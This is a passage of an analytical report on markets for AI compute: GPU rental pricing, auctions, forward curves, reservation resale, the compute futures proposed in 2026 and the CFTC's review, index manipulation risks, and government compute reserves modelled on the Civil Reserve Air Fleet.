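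A price that follows supply would separate the cost of running a chip from the value of having one. *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) calculates such a price with the methods that electricity grids use. The price of an AI request includes electricity at the local rate, a charge for the site's power limit when demand reaches it, and a charge for GPU time when GPUs are scarce. Electricity is a tiny part of a chip's rent. An H100 uses about 0.7 kilowatt-hours an hour, which costs less than 5 cents at the average rate of $0.065 per kilowatt-hour in *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026), a simulation of a provider that sells its spare capacity. The rest of a $3 hourly rent pays for the chip, the building and scarcity, so rents can rise and fall a lot.

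Scarcity can also change much faster than a price list. In the simulation, a model launch on a Wednesday afternoon doubles the load on the provider's larger model within an hour. In the baseline, which represents current practice, the provider sells spare capacity at half the normal price all week, so the price doesn't change as the spare chips run out. A price that rose during the launch would leave capacity for the buyers who valued it most, but a startup in the middle of a training run would need protection from the increase.

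### Auctions

Sellers can use auctions to find a price they don't know in advance. OneChronos is developing auctions for compute with Auctionomics, a firm co-founded by Paul Milgrom, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on auction theory. Bloomberg reports that the plan uses combinatorial auctions, in which buyers bid on packages of items, and that these could set a price for every chip in every hour.

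The startup needs to bid on a package because half a cluster is useless to it. Suppose a provider offers 64 chips, and the startup bids $4 per chip-hour, or $256 an hour, but only for all 64. Two other companies want 32 chips each and bid $3 per chip-hour, for a total of $192 an hour. The startup wins, and under one well-known rule it pays what the others would have paid, which is $3 per chip-hour. If the others bid $4.50, their total of $288 beats the startup's bid, and the startup gets no chips and pays nothing. If the provider sold each chip separately, the startup might win 40 and have to pay for chips it couldn't use.

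If issuers auctioned March certificates in December, the startup would get a forward price directly. PJM does much the same with power plants' capacity, which it auctions years ahead. An auction of machines that are idle today would reveal only the spot price. Both kinds of auction need many bidders and plenty of chips, and the largest providers have little reason to take part while they can sell out without an auction. The best combination of packages also becomes very hard to compute as the number of chips, places and dates grows.

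### Forward curves

A forward curve lists prices for a series of future dates. Silicon Data publishes one for several chips, reaching up to 36 months ahead. CFA UK explains that these are not forecasts. Silicon Data works them out from what customers now pay for rentals of different lengths. Suppose that in early December a three-month rental costs $3.00 an hour and a four-month rental costs $3.20. The only difference between them is March, so the implied price for March is

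4 × $3.20 − 3 × $3.00 = $3.80

This is also a no-arbitrage rule, but it doesn't involve storage. If March certificates sold for much more than $3.80, a trader could rent for four months, sublet the first three and sell March at a profit. The rule links one future price to others, but all of them still depend on what people expect and how much they will pay for certainty.

The trade works only if the trader is allowed to sublet. AWS forbids it, although SemiAnalysis has heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts. *Pricing Portfolios of Compute Capacity Contracts* treats a calculated price for a non-transferable reservation as only indicative, because no trader can profit by correcting it. Discounts for longer rentals also distort the calculated price. If the provider cut the four-month price to $2.90 to win a longer commitment, the implied price for March would be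 $2.60, even if everyone expected rents to stay at $3. According to *TokenBank*, Rogers and Cliff modelled a similar trade in ordinary cloud computing, in which a broker buys long reservations at a discount and resells them in shorter pieces, but Cartlidge and Clamp found that the profit disappeared once they corrected the accounting and included competing offers.

Traders can also set a forward curve by betting on future rents. In July 2026 Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on future events, opened markets on the rents of B200, H200 and A100 chips up to a year ahead, according to Smalera. Ornn's index determines the results. Denk and Shehdula, researchers at the data company Allium, compared these markets with similar ones on Polymarket, another betting exchange. They examined whether the prices predict final rents or mainly follow current ones, and what would have to change before a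 company could use these markets to hedge a large bill. If the prices merely follow current rents, the startup can learn little from them that it couldn't learn from the index.

The accuracy of both kinds of curve depends on the rental prices behind them. According to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*, neither Silicon Data nor Ornn can see the private contracts between the largest companies, and the spot prices they collect from smaller neoclouds tend to move more. Compute Desk says it builds its indexes from verified private deals for large reservations, which should be closer to the price of a certificate than hourly rents are.

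Even a good curve doesn't include the risk that a particular seller will default, so the startup has to subtract that risk for its own issuer. If the March price on the curve is $3.80 and the issuer is likely to default in one in ten of the high-price cases, a 7.5% deduction lowers the certificate's value to about $3.52. At $3, the certificate would still be a good buy, unless the low price is a sign that the issuer is in trouble.

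## Reselling guarantees and trading compute futures

If the startup abandons its training run in February, it can recover the March rent by selling its certificate, but only if the terms allow a sale and it finds a buyer.

### Which reservations a buyer can pass on

AWS forbids customers to resell Capacity Blocks or future-dated reservations, and its marketplace for reserved instances transfers only a discount.

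Neoclouds negotiate large contracts individually and have good reason to refuse transfers. If a neocloud has borrowed against a five-year commitment from Microsoft, its lenders won't want a startup to take Microsoft's place. Some renters sublet instead, according to SemiAnalysis. This doesn't hurt the provider, because the original customer still owes the rent. But the subtenant depends on both the provider to run the machines and the original customer to keep paying for them.

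A prepaid one-month certificate is easier to transfer because the new holder owes the issuer nothing. The closest product on sale is on the Computable marketplace, where users buy, sell and redeem H100 hours by calendar week. The startup's term sheet, by contrast, lets the certificate pass to a new holder only as a whole. This keeps the cluster together but prevents a holder that finishes early from selling the remaining days. If the startup's run ended after 20 days, the other ten would be 15,360 GPU-hours, worth $46,080 at $3 per GPU-hour. A better clause would let holders divide a certificate by date but not by number of chips.

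The startup can resell only if it finds a buyer who wants 64 H100s in that data centre on those dates, and every day of searching after the start date wastes $4,608 of chip time. EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026) reports that Jasper Zhang, who runs the GPU company Hyperbolic, has proposed a market for such unused capacity. Zhang argues that a company can protect itself against rising rents and still end up paying for machines it no longer needs. Most of the trading venues planned in 2026 would not solve that problem, because their contracts deal only with the rent.

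### The futures designed in 2026

In a futures trade, the exchange's clearing house stands between the two sides, so neither has to worry about whether the other can pay.

CME's design is described in the most detail. In CME Group's *Compute Futures*, each contract on Silicon Data's H100 or B200 index covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for an average month. The price moves in steps of one cent per GPU-hour, or $7.30 per contract. CME plans to list monthly contracts up to 36 months ahead and settle them all in cash.

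Its main American rival, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), said in May that it would offer futures on Ornn's price index, according to Markets Media. Nodal Exchange followed in September with a plan to use Compute Desk's indexes. The press release *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026) mentions Nodal's plan and describes the European futures that began trading on 3 December. These trade on PM MTF, a venue regulated in Cyprus that admits only professional traders as members.

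Betting exchanges have simpler products. Polymarket US followed Kalshi in August by filing plans for bets on GPU rents. In one of Polymarket's contracts, "yes" pays if Ornn's H100 index is at least $2.50 on 15 March 2027, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket US Files AI Compute Contracts as CFTC Seeks Standards*. This is a crude hedge for the startup, because "yes" pays the same whether the index is $2.51 or $6.

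| Venue | Price that decides the payment | Contract | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME | Silicon Data's on-demand rents at neoclouds | Monthly futures on H100 and B200 chips | Under review until 8 January 2027 |
| ICE | Ornn's completed spot rentals | Futures on several GPU models | Planned |
| Nodal | Compute Desk's rents for one-year reservations | Futures for the American market | Planned |
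| PM MTF | Compute Desk's rents for one-year reservations | Quarterly futures on H100, H200, B200 and B300 chips | Trading since 3 December |
| Polymarket US | Ornn's indexes | Yes-or-no bets on the level of an index | Filed in August |

### Hedging the startup's bill

The startup needs 46,080 GPU-hours in March. Each CME contract is for 730 hours, so 63 contracts would cover 45,990 hours, all but 90 of what it needs. Suppose the startup buys them in December at $3, and its own rent in March equals the index.

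| Rent in March | Bill for the 64 chips | Result on 63 contracts | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $92,160 | Pays $45,990 | $138,150 |
| $3 | $138,240 | Nothing | $138,240 |
| $6 | $276,480 | Receives $137,970 | $138,510 |

The net cost hardly changes, and the difference of a few hundred dollars comes from the 90 uncovered hours. The startup also faces two risks that are not in the table.

One risk is running out of cash before March. A clearing house collects losses every day as the price moves. If the March price dropped to $2 in January, the startup would have to pay $45,990 then, two months before it saved anything on rent. If it couldn't pay, its broker would close the position. If the rent then jumped to $6, the startup would owe the full $276,480 to rent its chips, on top of the $45,990 it had already lost.

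The other is basis risk, the chance that the index and the startup's own rent move differently. CME's index follows on-demand rents, but the startup wants a reserved cluster. These prices can move in opposite directions, as when one-year contract prices rose about 38% and listed spot prices fell about 28% in the SemiAnalysis figures. Suppose the startup had bought its contracts at $3, and then the index had followed the spot price while the startup's rent followed the one-year price. It would have lost about $38,600 on the futures and paid about $190,800 for the machines, leaving it worse off than without the hedge. Compute Desk's index measures one-year reservations, which might suit a lender better, but a one-month booking falls between on-demand rental and a one-year reservation.

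Futures can also protect the startup if rents fall before it resells a certificate it already owns. If it sold 63 contracts at $3 and the rent fell to $2, it would gain $45,990 on the futures and resell the certificate for $92,160, for a total of $138,150. If the issuer barred resale, the futures gain would cover only a third of what the startup had paid. Zhang's resale market would therefore make the futures more useful to reservation holders.

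### Turning a position into machines

None of these hedges supplies chips, a gap that the financial technology company Architect wants to close. In May it announced an American futures exchange for compute after acquiring a CFTC-licensed exchange, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Architect also has an arrangement with Compute Desk, called ComputeConnect, that is meant to let traders turn a futures position into physical capacity (Chmiel 2026, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*).

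Older commodity exchanges have a similar procedure, the "exchange for physical". To use it, the startup would find a neocloud that had sold at least 63 contracts to protect itself against falling rents. With the March rent at $6, the two would privately agree that the neocloud supplies 64 chips at that price, and they would close their futures at $6 as well. The startup would receive $137,970 on the futures and pay $276,480 to rent the chips. Its net cost would be $138,510, the same as with cash settlement, but it would also have a cluster.

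The hard part is finding that neocloud, because trading firms without any chips will sell many of the contracts, and in a shortage a neocloud with 64 free H100s will have other customers waiting. A service that introduces the two sides would shorten the startup's search, but the startup would still have to compete with those customers for chips unless the contract obliges the seller to deliver.

An exchange could require delivery, as oil and grain exchanges do, by having the clearing house match sellers with buyers when the contract ends. If each contract covered one chip, as CME's does, the startup might get 63 chips from 63 sellers, and nothing would require those chips to be in the same building. A deliverable contract for training would have to cover a whole cluster, which for 64 chips is 46,720 GPU-hours a month. It would also need the specifications, accreditation and penalties of a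 certificate, which would make the future and the certificate nearly the same thing.

### How the indexes are built

Cash settlement makes the index all-important, since it decides who pays whom. The three main suppliers build theirs in different ways.

Silicon Data collects prices from cloud companies, data centres and private rentals and converts them to a standard hourly rate, according to 杨. CME's contracts use a version that excludes the hyperscalers. AWS changed its price list three times in 2026, and the exclusion keeps such changes from moving the settlement price, but it also leaves a smaller sample. Ornn uses only completed spot trades and says its index is the first for compute to do so. Completed trades are better evidence than advertised prices, but using only spot trades limits the index to the spot market.

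Compute Desk relies on private deals for large reservations, which is how companies buy most compute. It estimates the American rent for a one-year reservation by combining these deals with prices that neoclouds publish, according to *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures*. A separate company, General Index, calculates and publishes the result, which is a useful safeguard, though traders still have to trust that the private deals are a fair sample.

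### How a large provider could move an index

In its August request for comment, the CFTC described several ways a provider might manipulate a settlement price. It could change its posted rate, move chips into or out of a marketplace whose trades count towards the index, or trade or refrain from trading during the hours when the index provider takes its readings.

A provider that has sold out can double its list price without losing any customers, because it has nothing left to sell. An index based on posted rates is therefore least reliable during a shortage, when the most money depends on it.

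Completed trades cost more to fake, but the sums can still favour the manipulator. Take an invented index that averages every on-demand H100 hour sold on one marketplace, normally 10,000 hours a day at $3. A provider holds 1,000 futures, covering 730,000 GPU-hours. Each day it buys another 2,000 hours at $6 from a company it secretly owns, which moves the index to

(10,000 × $3 + 2,000 × $6) ÷ 12,000 = $3.50

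If the futures settle on the average for a 30-day month, the provider gains $365,000. The $6 an hour stays within its own group, so its only cost is the marketplace's fee, which at 5% would be $18,000. Even if it bought from strangers and overpaid by $3 an hour, the overpayment would total only $180,000.

Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, has warned about such trades between related companies, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on reporting by the Financial Times and The Information. The article also quotes Andrawes Bahou, Compute Desk's chief executive, who told the CFTC that indexes based on on-demand and short-term rentals are likely to be manipulated because few trades take place and moving the price is cheap. Bahou sells a rival index built mostly on larger deals, but the arithmetic supports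 his point.

An index provider can make manipulation more expensive by using the median price. In the example, the median would stay at $3 however much the compute provider paid for its 2,000 hours, because five sixths of the trading would still be at the normal price. Excluding trades between related companies would also help, if the index provider can find out who owns whom. A limit of 100 futures contracts per trader, for example, would reduce the compute provider's gain to $36,500, and buying hours from strangers would no longer be profitable.

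These defences work less well against a company so large that its ordinary business moves the market. If Microsoft rented a neocloud's spare chips on a long contract, on-demand rents would rise because fewer chips were left, and nobody could easily show that Microsoft had done it to profit from futures.

Index providers may have conflicts of interest. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, according to CME Group's (2026) announcement of the contracts. DRW has decided to trade the Silicon Data products and plans to use three of its trading teams in the compute market, according to 金融界. Commodity firms often invest in the markets they trade, so this doesn't imply misconduct. But rivals will want to know that DRW can't influence the index or see it before they do.

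### The regulator's review

An American exchange can list a new future by certifying to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law or by asking the CFTC for approval. Either way, it cannot legally list a contract that traders could readily manipulate. Under the CFTC's guidance, a price used for cash settlement should be reliable, publicly available and timely, and should come from a reasonably liquid market.

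The August request shows how far compute is from meeting that standard. The CFTC believed that most of the market's economic value lies in private deals, which tend to stay undisclosed. It doubted that GPU-hours are interchangeable and asked whether it should allow futures that settle on data it may be unable to observe or verify. It wanted to know whether exchanges should have to share information with every marketplace and provider that feeds an index, and how to estimate the deliverable supply on which position limits would depend. It also asked whether a futures market would change what providers publish, since a company that knows its posted rate will affect futures payouts has a new reason to adjust it or stop posting it.

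CME had planned to start trading on 5 October. On 21 September the CFTC said the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). The public comment period ended on 20 October. On 4 November CME agreed to extend the review by another 60 days, to 8 January 2027, on the condition that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract in the meantime. CME presumably wants to open first because traders tend to gather on the first exchange to offer a contract and then stay there.

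CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, questioned the long review of its compute futures when Kalshi already offered something similar, according to *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026). His complaint has some merit, since Kalshi's markets also depend on an index, but it is as much a reason to examine Kalshi more closely as to decide on CME's contract sooner. The CFTC can also suspend a contract that an exchange has certified itself, as it had done in July with CME's round-the-clock crude oil contract.

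The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs compute futures, told the CFTC that without an American market, trading might move abroad or scatter across smaller platforms. The opening in Cyprus is an early sign of this, although members can trade there only if they find counterparties. The CFTC seems unwilling to hurry. It planned more meetings with index providers, and a person familiar with its thinking told the Financial Times that it wanted a sound market from the start and would not act under pressure from Wall Street. As of early December, no exchange had a CFTC-reviewed compute future open for trading in the United States.

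### Does trade move chips to their best use?

The main argument for tradable access is that chips should go to whoever can do the most with them. If the startup's run is worth $150,000 to it and another company would pay $276,480 for the same month, both can gain from a sale. The startup can train later, and the chips are used for more valuable work. Without a right to resell, the startup would either run its own job or leave the machines idle.

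This argument supports certificates and transferable reservations. Cash-settled futures reallocate chips only indirectly, when a holder postpones its work because the March price is high.

Even for certificates, the highest bidder isn't always the best user. A large AI lab can outbid a university group because it has more money, whatever the merits of their projects. Supporters of resale can reply that the university may be better off with a certificate it can sell, since it could use the proceeds to buy two months of chips when rents fall. This is true if the group owns the certificate and may spend the money on compute, but resale doesn't help a group that never had a certificate.

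Critics also fear hoarding. A speculator can store wheat for years to push up its price, but March compute hours that nobody uses by the end of the month are lost. A speculator who holds March certificates therefore has to sell them before or during March, and selling a large enough stock would push the price back down. Hoarding to keep compute from a rival is more dangerous, because the hoarder is willing to leave the chips idle. Taking 10,000 H100s off the market for 30 days at $3 per chip-hour costs $21.6 million, which is little to a company that spends billions on chips each year.

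The obvious answer is a use-it-or-lose-it rule, under which the exchange gives the holder's machines to somebody else if they sit idle for, say, 24 hours. The rule needs some leeway, or the startup could lose its cluster because its training data arrived two days late. European electricity grids use a gentler version for rights to send power across borders. If the holder doesn't use its right, the grid operator sells the capacity for that day and pays the holder the proceeds.

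Holders can also pretend to use their capacity. Airlines that had to use 80% of their airport slots to keep them have flown nearly empty planes, even though doing so is expensive. Running meaningless arithmetic on a rented GPU costs the renter nothing extra if the price includes electricity. Telemetry would show that the chip was busy, and the exchange could hardly inspect the job without exposing customers' secrets.

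Holding limits are therefore the better protection against a rich rival. An exchange might limit each company to a tenth of the certificates for any month, counting those held by its subsidiaries and anyone acting on its behalf. The registry that prevents double selling would already record each holder. Market makers, traders who always stand ready to buy and sell, need a stock of certificates, so the limit shouldn't apply to them in the same way. They could hold more if they had to sell all their certificates before the start date.

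Holding limits have no effect on chips that never reach the exchange. AWS had largely sold its 2027 capacity by October, and a handful of labs accounted for much of the demand. A tenth of the certificates might be a tiny fraction of all H100s, so a company could obey the limit and still dominate the market through private contracts.

### Does trade reveal prices?

Public trades would help small buyers judge a quote, and futures would add the market's estimate of next year's rents, which an index of current rents cannot provide. The CFTC accepts this and says in its request that futures could show investors where the AI economy is heading. Al Bayan suggests that compute futures may eventually matter more as an indicator than as a place to trade.

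A benchmark can serve as a reference for a market without covering all of it. Al Bayan notes that West Texas Intermediate is a small part of world oil output but serves as a reference for much of the rest. However, a trader who holds an oil future until it expires can demand delivery of the oil, which keeps the future's price close to the price of oil. Cash-settled compute futures don't give traders this right, so their prices will stay close to their index even if the index is wrong.

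The problem is worse because the market is concentrated. Nvidia controls the supply of chips, hyperscalers hold most of the capacity, and a few AI labs account for much of the demand. When there are few sellers, a public price may help them as much as it helps buyers, because each seller can quickly see whether the others have cut their rental prices and match them. An index that reported prices with a delay and never named the seller would make this matching harder, but it would also be less useful to traders, who want prices quickly.

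The complaint that speculators merely gamble on rents is weaker than these. The startup wants to fix its March rent and a neocloud may want to fix two years of rent on 1,000 chips, so their trades will rarely match, and somebody has to take on the unmatched risk. Jump Trading has set up a team to do so with its own money and plans to act as market maker for CME's contracts, according to 金融界. Speculators can still drive a thin market to unreasonable prices for a while, and retail traders could lose money in a market they don't understand. The CFTC asked what protections retail customers would need and whether it should be concerned about perpetual futures, which have no end date.

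### Does trade help to build data centres?

Futures may help most with financing. A lender that accepts GPUs as collateral doesn't know what they will earn in two years. In *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*, Kutler (2026) reports that Don Wilson, whose firm DRW would profit from the trading, argues that better tools for managing that risk would lower the cost of capital. *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue* cites BCG Institute's view that more liquid and transparent compute markets could unlock up to $140 billion a year. That would be 39% of the $360 billion market of 2025, or 6% of the $2.3 trillion that the institute projects for 2030, and futures would account for only part of it.

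Compute futures can protect a neocloud from falling rents. Suppose one with 1,000 H100s sells 1,000 contracts for each of the next 24 months at $3 an hour, which fixes its income at $2.19 million a month. If the rent falls to $2, its chips earn only $1.46 million, but the futures pay the other $730,000. A bank can lend against that income more confidently than against a guess about rents.

If rents rise to $6, the chips earn $4.38 million a month and the futures lose $2.19 million, which leaves the neocloud with the income it planned. But the clearing house requires it to cover the losses on all 24 months as soon as prices move. That is $52.6 million, or a full year of the higher rent, so the neocloud might go bankrupt while its chips were earning twice what it expected. If its data centre were late, it would have no rent from the chips to offset the losses.

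The neocloud could avoid the sudden demand for cash through a private contract with its lender, which could accept a claim on the chips as security. This suits a company financing one building, but it gives up the clearing house's protection and the public price. Alternatively, the neocloud could hedge only half its hours. Either way, it needs a buyer willing to lock in rental prices two or three years ahead, when the H100 may be nearly obsolete. CME can list contracts for the next 36 months, but it's possible that nobody will trade the last 24.

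Carmen Li, whose company supplies CME's index, says futures cannot fix weak demand or bad investment, but they let a company separate the risk of falling prices from the risks of its own business. For example, a neocloud that can't find tenants would collect on its futures only if the market rent also fell.

### Who may receive the chips

A company that can't legally import advanced chips may try to rent them, and a chain of certificate resales would be a convenient way to hide who is renting. Each certificate gives its buyer access to 64 powerful chips. Cash-settled futures mostly avoid this problem because buyers receive only money, so the exchange's usual checks on traders' identities cover most of the risk. The CFTC asked whether compute markets raise greater concerns about money laundering and customer identity than older commodities do, and it called compute "geopolitically sensitive".

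Screening only the first buyer doesn't solve this. If the startup sells its certificate five days before the start, the issuer needs to know the new holder before handing over the machines. The practical answer is to screen companies in advance and let certificates pass only between approved ones. The registry would reject any other transfer, just as it rejects a second certificate for the same chips. Shell companies could still pass the screening, and an approved holder could secretly let someone else log in, so the issuer would have to forbid unregistered subletting and check who uses the machines after delivery.

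Letting the issuer approve buyers would also give it a way to cheat. If the rent has risen from $3 to $6 an hour, the issuer might reject the startup's buyer on vague security grounds, leaving the startup with a cluster it can't use, then offer to take the cluster back cheaply and rent it out at the new price. The exchange should therefore screen buyers itself and publish the grounds for refusal. If an issuer still wants to reject an approved buyer, it should have to buy the certificate from the startup at the current market price. At $6 an hour that would cost $276,480, so the issuer would gain nothing by refusing.

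## Access guaranteed by governments

Unlike the startup, a government that wants chips for epidemic research or for defending the power grid can't know in advance when it will need them. It can pay providers to stand ready, as the American military pays airlines, or buy its own machines. It can also order a company to serve it first, which might take away the startup's 64 chips in the middle of March.

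### A computing reserve for emergencies

In March 2020, American agencies, universities and companies began pooling their supercomputers for research on COVID-19. The consortium grew to 43 members and supported more than 100 projects, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). But the organisers had to improvise, and other scientists' projects had to wait while the consortium used their machines. The council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, therefore published a blueprint for a permanent reserve, whose rules and agreements would be written before the next crisis.

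Under the blueprint, government agencies, universities, nonprofits and companies would offer computers, software, data and experts. Researchers applying for time would have to show that they were ready to start and that their work could affect the crisis. A program office would run the reserve and write criteria for starting and ending an activation in each foreseeable kind of emergency. A separate federal body would have to approve each activation, and the office could also request one in a crisis that met none of the criteria. This separation protects the reserve's ordinary users, because an office set up to respond to emergencies has some reason to seek activations, and each one takes machines away from other work.

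The blueprint also calls for at least one exercise a year to test the machines and software and to introduce the computing staff to the people who would use the machines, such as epidemiologists.

The office and the software linking the computers would cost about $2 million a year each. The main cost is extra capacity. Agencies' experience with similar arrangements suggested that they need 20% more capacity than their normal work requires, so the blueprint budgets 20% of an agency's yearly spending on computing for it. A federal centre that needs 1,000 chips would buy 1,200. The extra 200 would do ordinary research until an emergency, when the centre would have to hand over far more than those 200. If it gave up 600, its own researchers would be left with 600, 40% fewer than they need.

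The 20% therefore pays for the right to interrupt, unlike the 20% reserve PJM wanted, which exists so that the grid doesn't have to interrupt anyone. The blueprint doesn't specify how large a share a centre must give up or how quickly, and it offers nothing to researchers who lose computing time.

It is also vague about whether members could refuse, referring only to providers that "opt in" and volunteer part of their machines. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, had argued in the consultation that a member should not be able to opt out once its machines matched an identified need. Without such a rule, commercial members would be most likely to withdraw during a shortage, when the reserve would have the most trouble replacing them.

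Progress since 2021 has been slow. In the presentation *National Strategic Computing Reserve (NSCR)*, Parashar (2022), one of the blueprint's writers, listed the next steps as exercises, workshops and closer study of questions such as incentives and triggers. The blueprint had asked for an exercise every year, but the first took place nearly three years later, on 21 August 2024. IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025) summarises the exercise, in which twenty experts discussed a gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and a volcanic eruption in the Pacific Northwest but activated no computers. The experts had still not settled what the reserve was for, and they found that agencies lacked the legal authority to cooperate on it.

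NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists a pilot office for the reserve and describes it as an initiative "to envision a pathway" to rapid access. NITRD says the idea was inspired by the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's store of medical supplies. The stockpile is a poor model because GPU-hours, unlike vaccines, cannot be stored. The blueprint's comparison with civilian ships and aircraft, which their owners use until the government calls for them, fits compute much better.

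### How the military reserves airliners

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet dates from 1951. Airlines sign contracts to lend aircraft and crews to the military in an emergency. By September 2024 the fleet had 441 aircraft from 27 airlines, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024). The military can call them up in three stages, for a regional crisis, a major war or a national mobilisation. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, put the stages at 78, 291 and 927 aircraft at the time. Airlines had 24 hours to respond to the two smaller call-ups and 48 hours for the largest.

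Airlines get no payment for standing ready, but they gain the right to bid for the military's peacetime business. When they fly, the military pays a preset rate based on average costs plus a return. The guaranteed part of that business was $379 million in the 2007 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF)*. In the years after the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began, guaranteed business averaged only about 20% of the fleet's business, according to *Issues Regarding the Current and Future Use of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, and the rest depended on how much the military needed to move.

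This costs the government little, but not every airline gets the reward. GAO found that Boeing 747s flew 94% of the military's commercial cargo missions in the first ten months of the 2002 fiscal year, because the military usually asked for an aircraft of that size. Airlines that owned 62% of the fleet's large cargo aircraft had no 747s and so couldn't bid. More than 40% of recent missions had not filled their 747s, and smaller aircraft might have flown them for less.

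A computing version of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet would restrict federal cloud contracts to companies that pledge chips for emergencies. AWS and Microsoft would have a good reason to join, but a neocloud that sells nothing to the government would not, so the reserve would have to pay it in some other way.

### Inspections and the cost of refusing

The military checks airlines more closely than anyone checks compute sellers. According to the U.S. Air Force's 2014 fact sheet *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, an airline must have provided comparable commercial service for a year before it can apply. Experienced pilots and maintenance staff then inspect its aircraft, training, crews and repair procedures on site. After it joins, the military reviews its safety, performance and finances every six months, and military pilots sometimes ride in the cockpit.

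One rule prevents airlines from relying on crews who are already committed to the military. Each aircraft needs at least four complete crews, and according to GAO, the airline may not count anyone who also serves in the National Guard or the military reserves. In a war, the armed forces would call those pilots up, leaving the airline without crews for aircraft it had promised. A computing reserve would need the same rule for chips. If a provider pledged its spare servers to the government and also relied on them to cover breakdowns for certificate holders, a call-up would leave the holders without spares.

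Only airlines in the fleet can compete for government air travel business, according to another Air & Space Forces Magazine article. The Air Force's fact sheet mentions no fine for a member that refuses a call-up. A refusal would break the airline's contract and presumably cost it that business. This threat works on an airline that earns a lot from the military, but it would be weak against a cloud company that could earn more from renting the same chips to an AI lab than from all its federal contracts.

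The military has rarely needed to compel airlines to fly. It first activated the fleet in August 1990, before the Gulf War, and called up more aircraft in January 1991. It activated the fleet again for the Iraq war in 2003 and for the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, officials gave the airlines a classified briefing and asked for volunteers. Five companies volunteered, and by 2024 they were landing five or six cargo flights a day in Poland. The fleet's manager, David Atkinson, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he tries to avoid activation because it disrupts the airlines' business. The power to compel probably makes it easier to find volunteers, but we can't tell from these cases how many airlines would have volunteered without it.

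The military also limits the disruption when it activates the fleet. Air Mobility Command, the part of the Air Force that manages it, guarantees that the smallest call-up will last at least seven days and that it will use each aircraft for at least 12 hours a day. A computing reserve should instead pay for every hour it holds the chips, because a provider can rent them out around the clock. If the government took 64 chips for a week and paid $3 per chip-hour for only half the time, the provider would lose $16,128 in rent.

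| | Civil Reserve Air Fleet | Computing reserve in the 2021 blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for standing ready | The right to bid for peacetime military business | Extra machines for federally funded centres, other incentives undecided |
| Payment during an emergency | Preset rates that cover costs and a return | Undecided for commercial providers |
| Who activates it | The head of US Transportation Command, with the defence secretary's approval | A federal body separate from the program office |
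| Time to respond | 24 or 48 hours | Not set |
| Checks | Inspections before joining and reviews every six months | At least one exercise a year |

### OpenAI's request for "strategic compute"

OpenAI asked Congress in May 2026 for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and operators under government control. This would give firmer access than a reserve that borrows other people's machines. In a letter to the leaders of both parties, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, compared strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil that the government stores in case of a disruption, but acknowledged that the two differ. His main example was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the laboratory already had the machine, its researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model securely when it became available.

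OpenAI has a commercial interest because it sells the models that government machines would run, and the letter promotes two of its cybersecurity programmes. The letter does not specify a sum of money, a number of chips or a bill, so Congress could not tell from it what the company thought would be enough.

The argument about timing is sound, though. Lehane points out that models improve within months, while new computing capacity takes much longer to build. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that an American data centre takes two years on average from approval to first operation. An agency that waits for a crisis before ordering one will get it too late. Owning the machines also removes the risk that a provider will prefer another customer.

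Unused GPU-hours can't be stored like oil, so the comparison with oil is misleading about cost. At $3 an hour each, leaving 10,000 H100s idle for a year would forgo about $263 million in rent. The government could avoid most of that waste by running ordinary research on the machines and interrupting it in an emergency, as the 2021 blueprint proposes. If Congress does pay for dedicated machines, it should also require that they can run any developer's models, so that agencies aren't tied to one supplier.

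### Allocations and vouchers

Most public schemes for researchers ration compute without guaranteeing it by a particular date. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, and researchers apply for its resources by answering calls for proposals (National Science Foundation [NSF], 2024). NSF has since reported that the pilot supported more than 800 projects with over 25 private partners. NSF is now setting up a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

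A successful applicant gets time on a machine only for as long as its owner keeps it running. The Department of Energy had lent the pilot a supercomputer called Summit, which it had originally planned to shut down at the end of 2023. It kept Summit running for some months without extra money, but the new closing date, in October 2024, was still less than halfway through the pilot. When a member of Congress asked how the agencies would fill the gap, the answer, according to the American Institute of Physics, was that the department might "lean in once again", which a commercial customer would be unlikely to accept as a guarantee.

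Under the IndiaAI Mission, India's government instead pays part of the bill when approved startups and researchers rent GPUs from private companies. If a scheme like this paid 40% of the example startup's bill, the startup would pay $82,944 instead of $138,240. But it would still have to find 64 available chips, and in a shortage the subsidy lets more buyers compete for the same machines.

A voucher for a fixed sum also leaves its holder exposed to price changes. A voucher worth $138,240 covers the cluster for the whole month at $3 an hour, but for only 15 days at $6. An award of hours on a public machine avoids this problem, but the holder may have to wait in a queue.

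These schemes suit research groups that can start in any month, and they cost less than setting machines aside. A group with a deadline needs access on a fixed date, which the agency could provide by buying certificates in advance and awarding those. The agency would then bear the price risk, and it could resell any certificates that groups no longer needed.

### Promises between states

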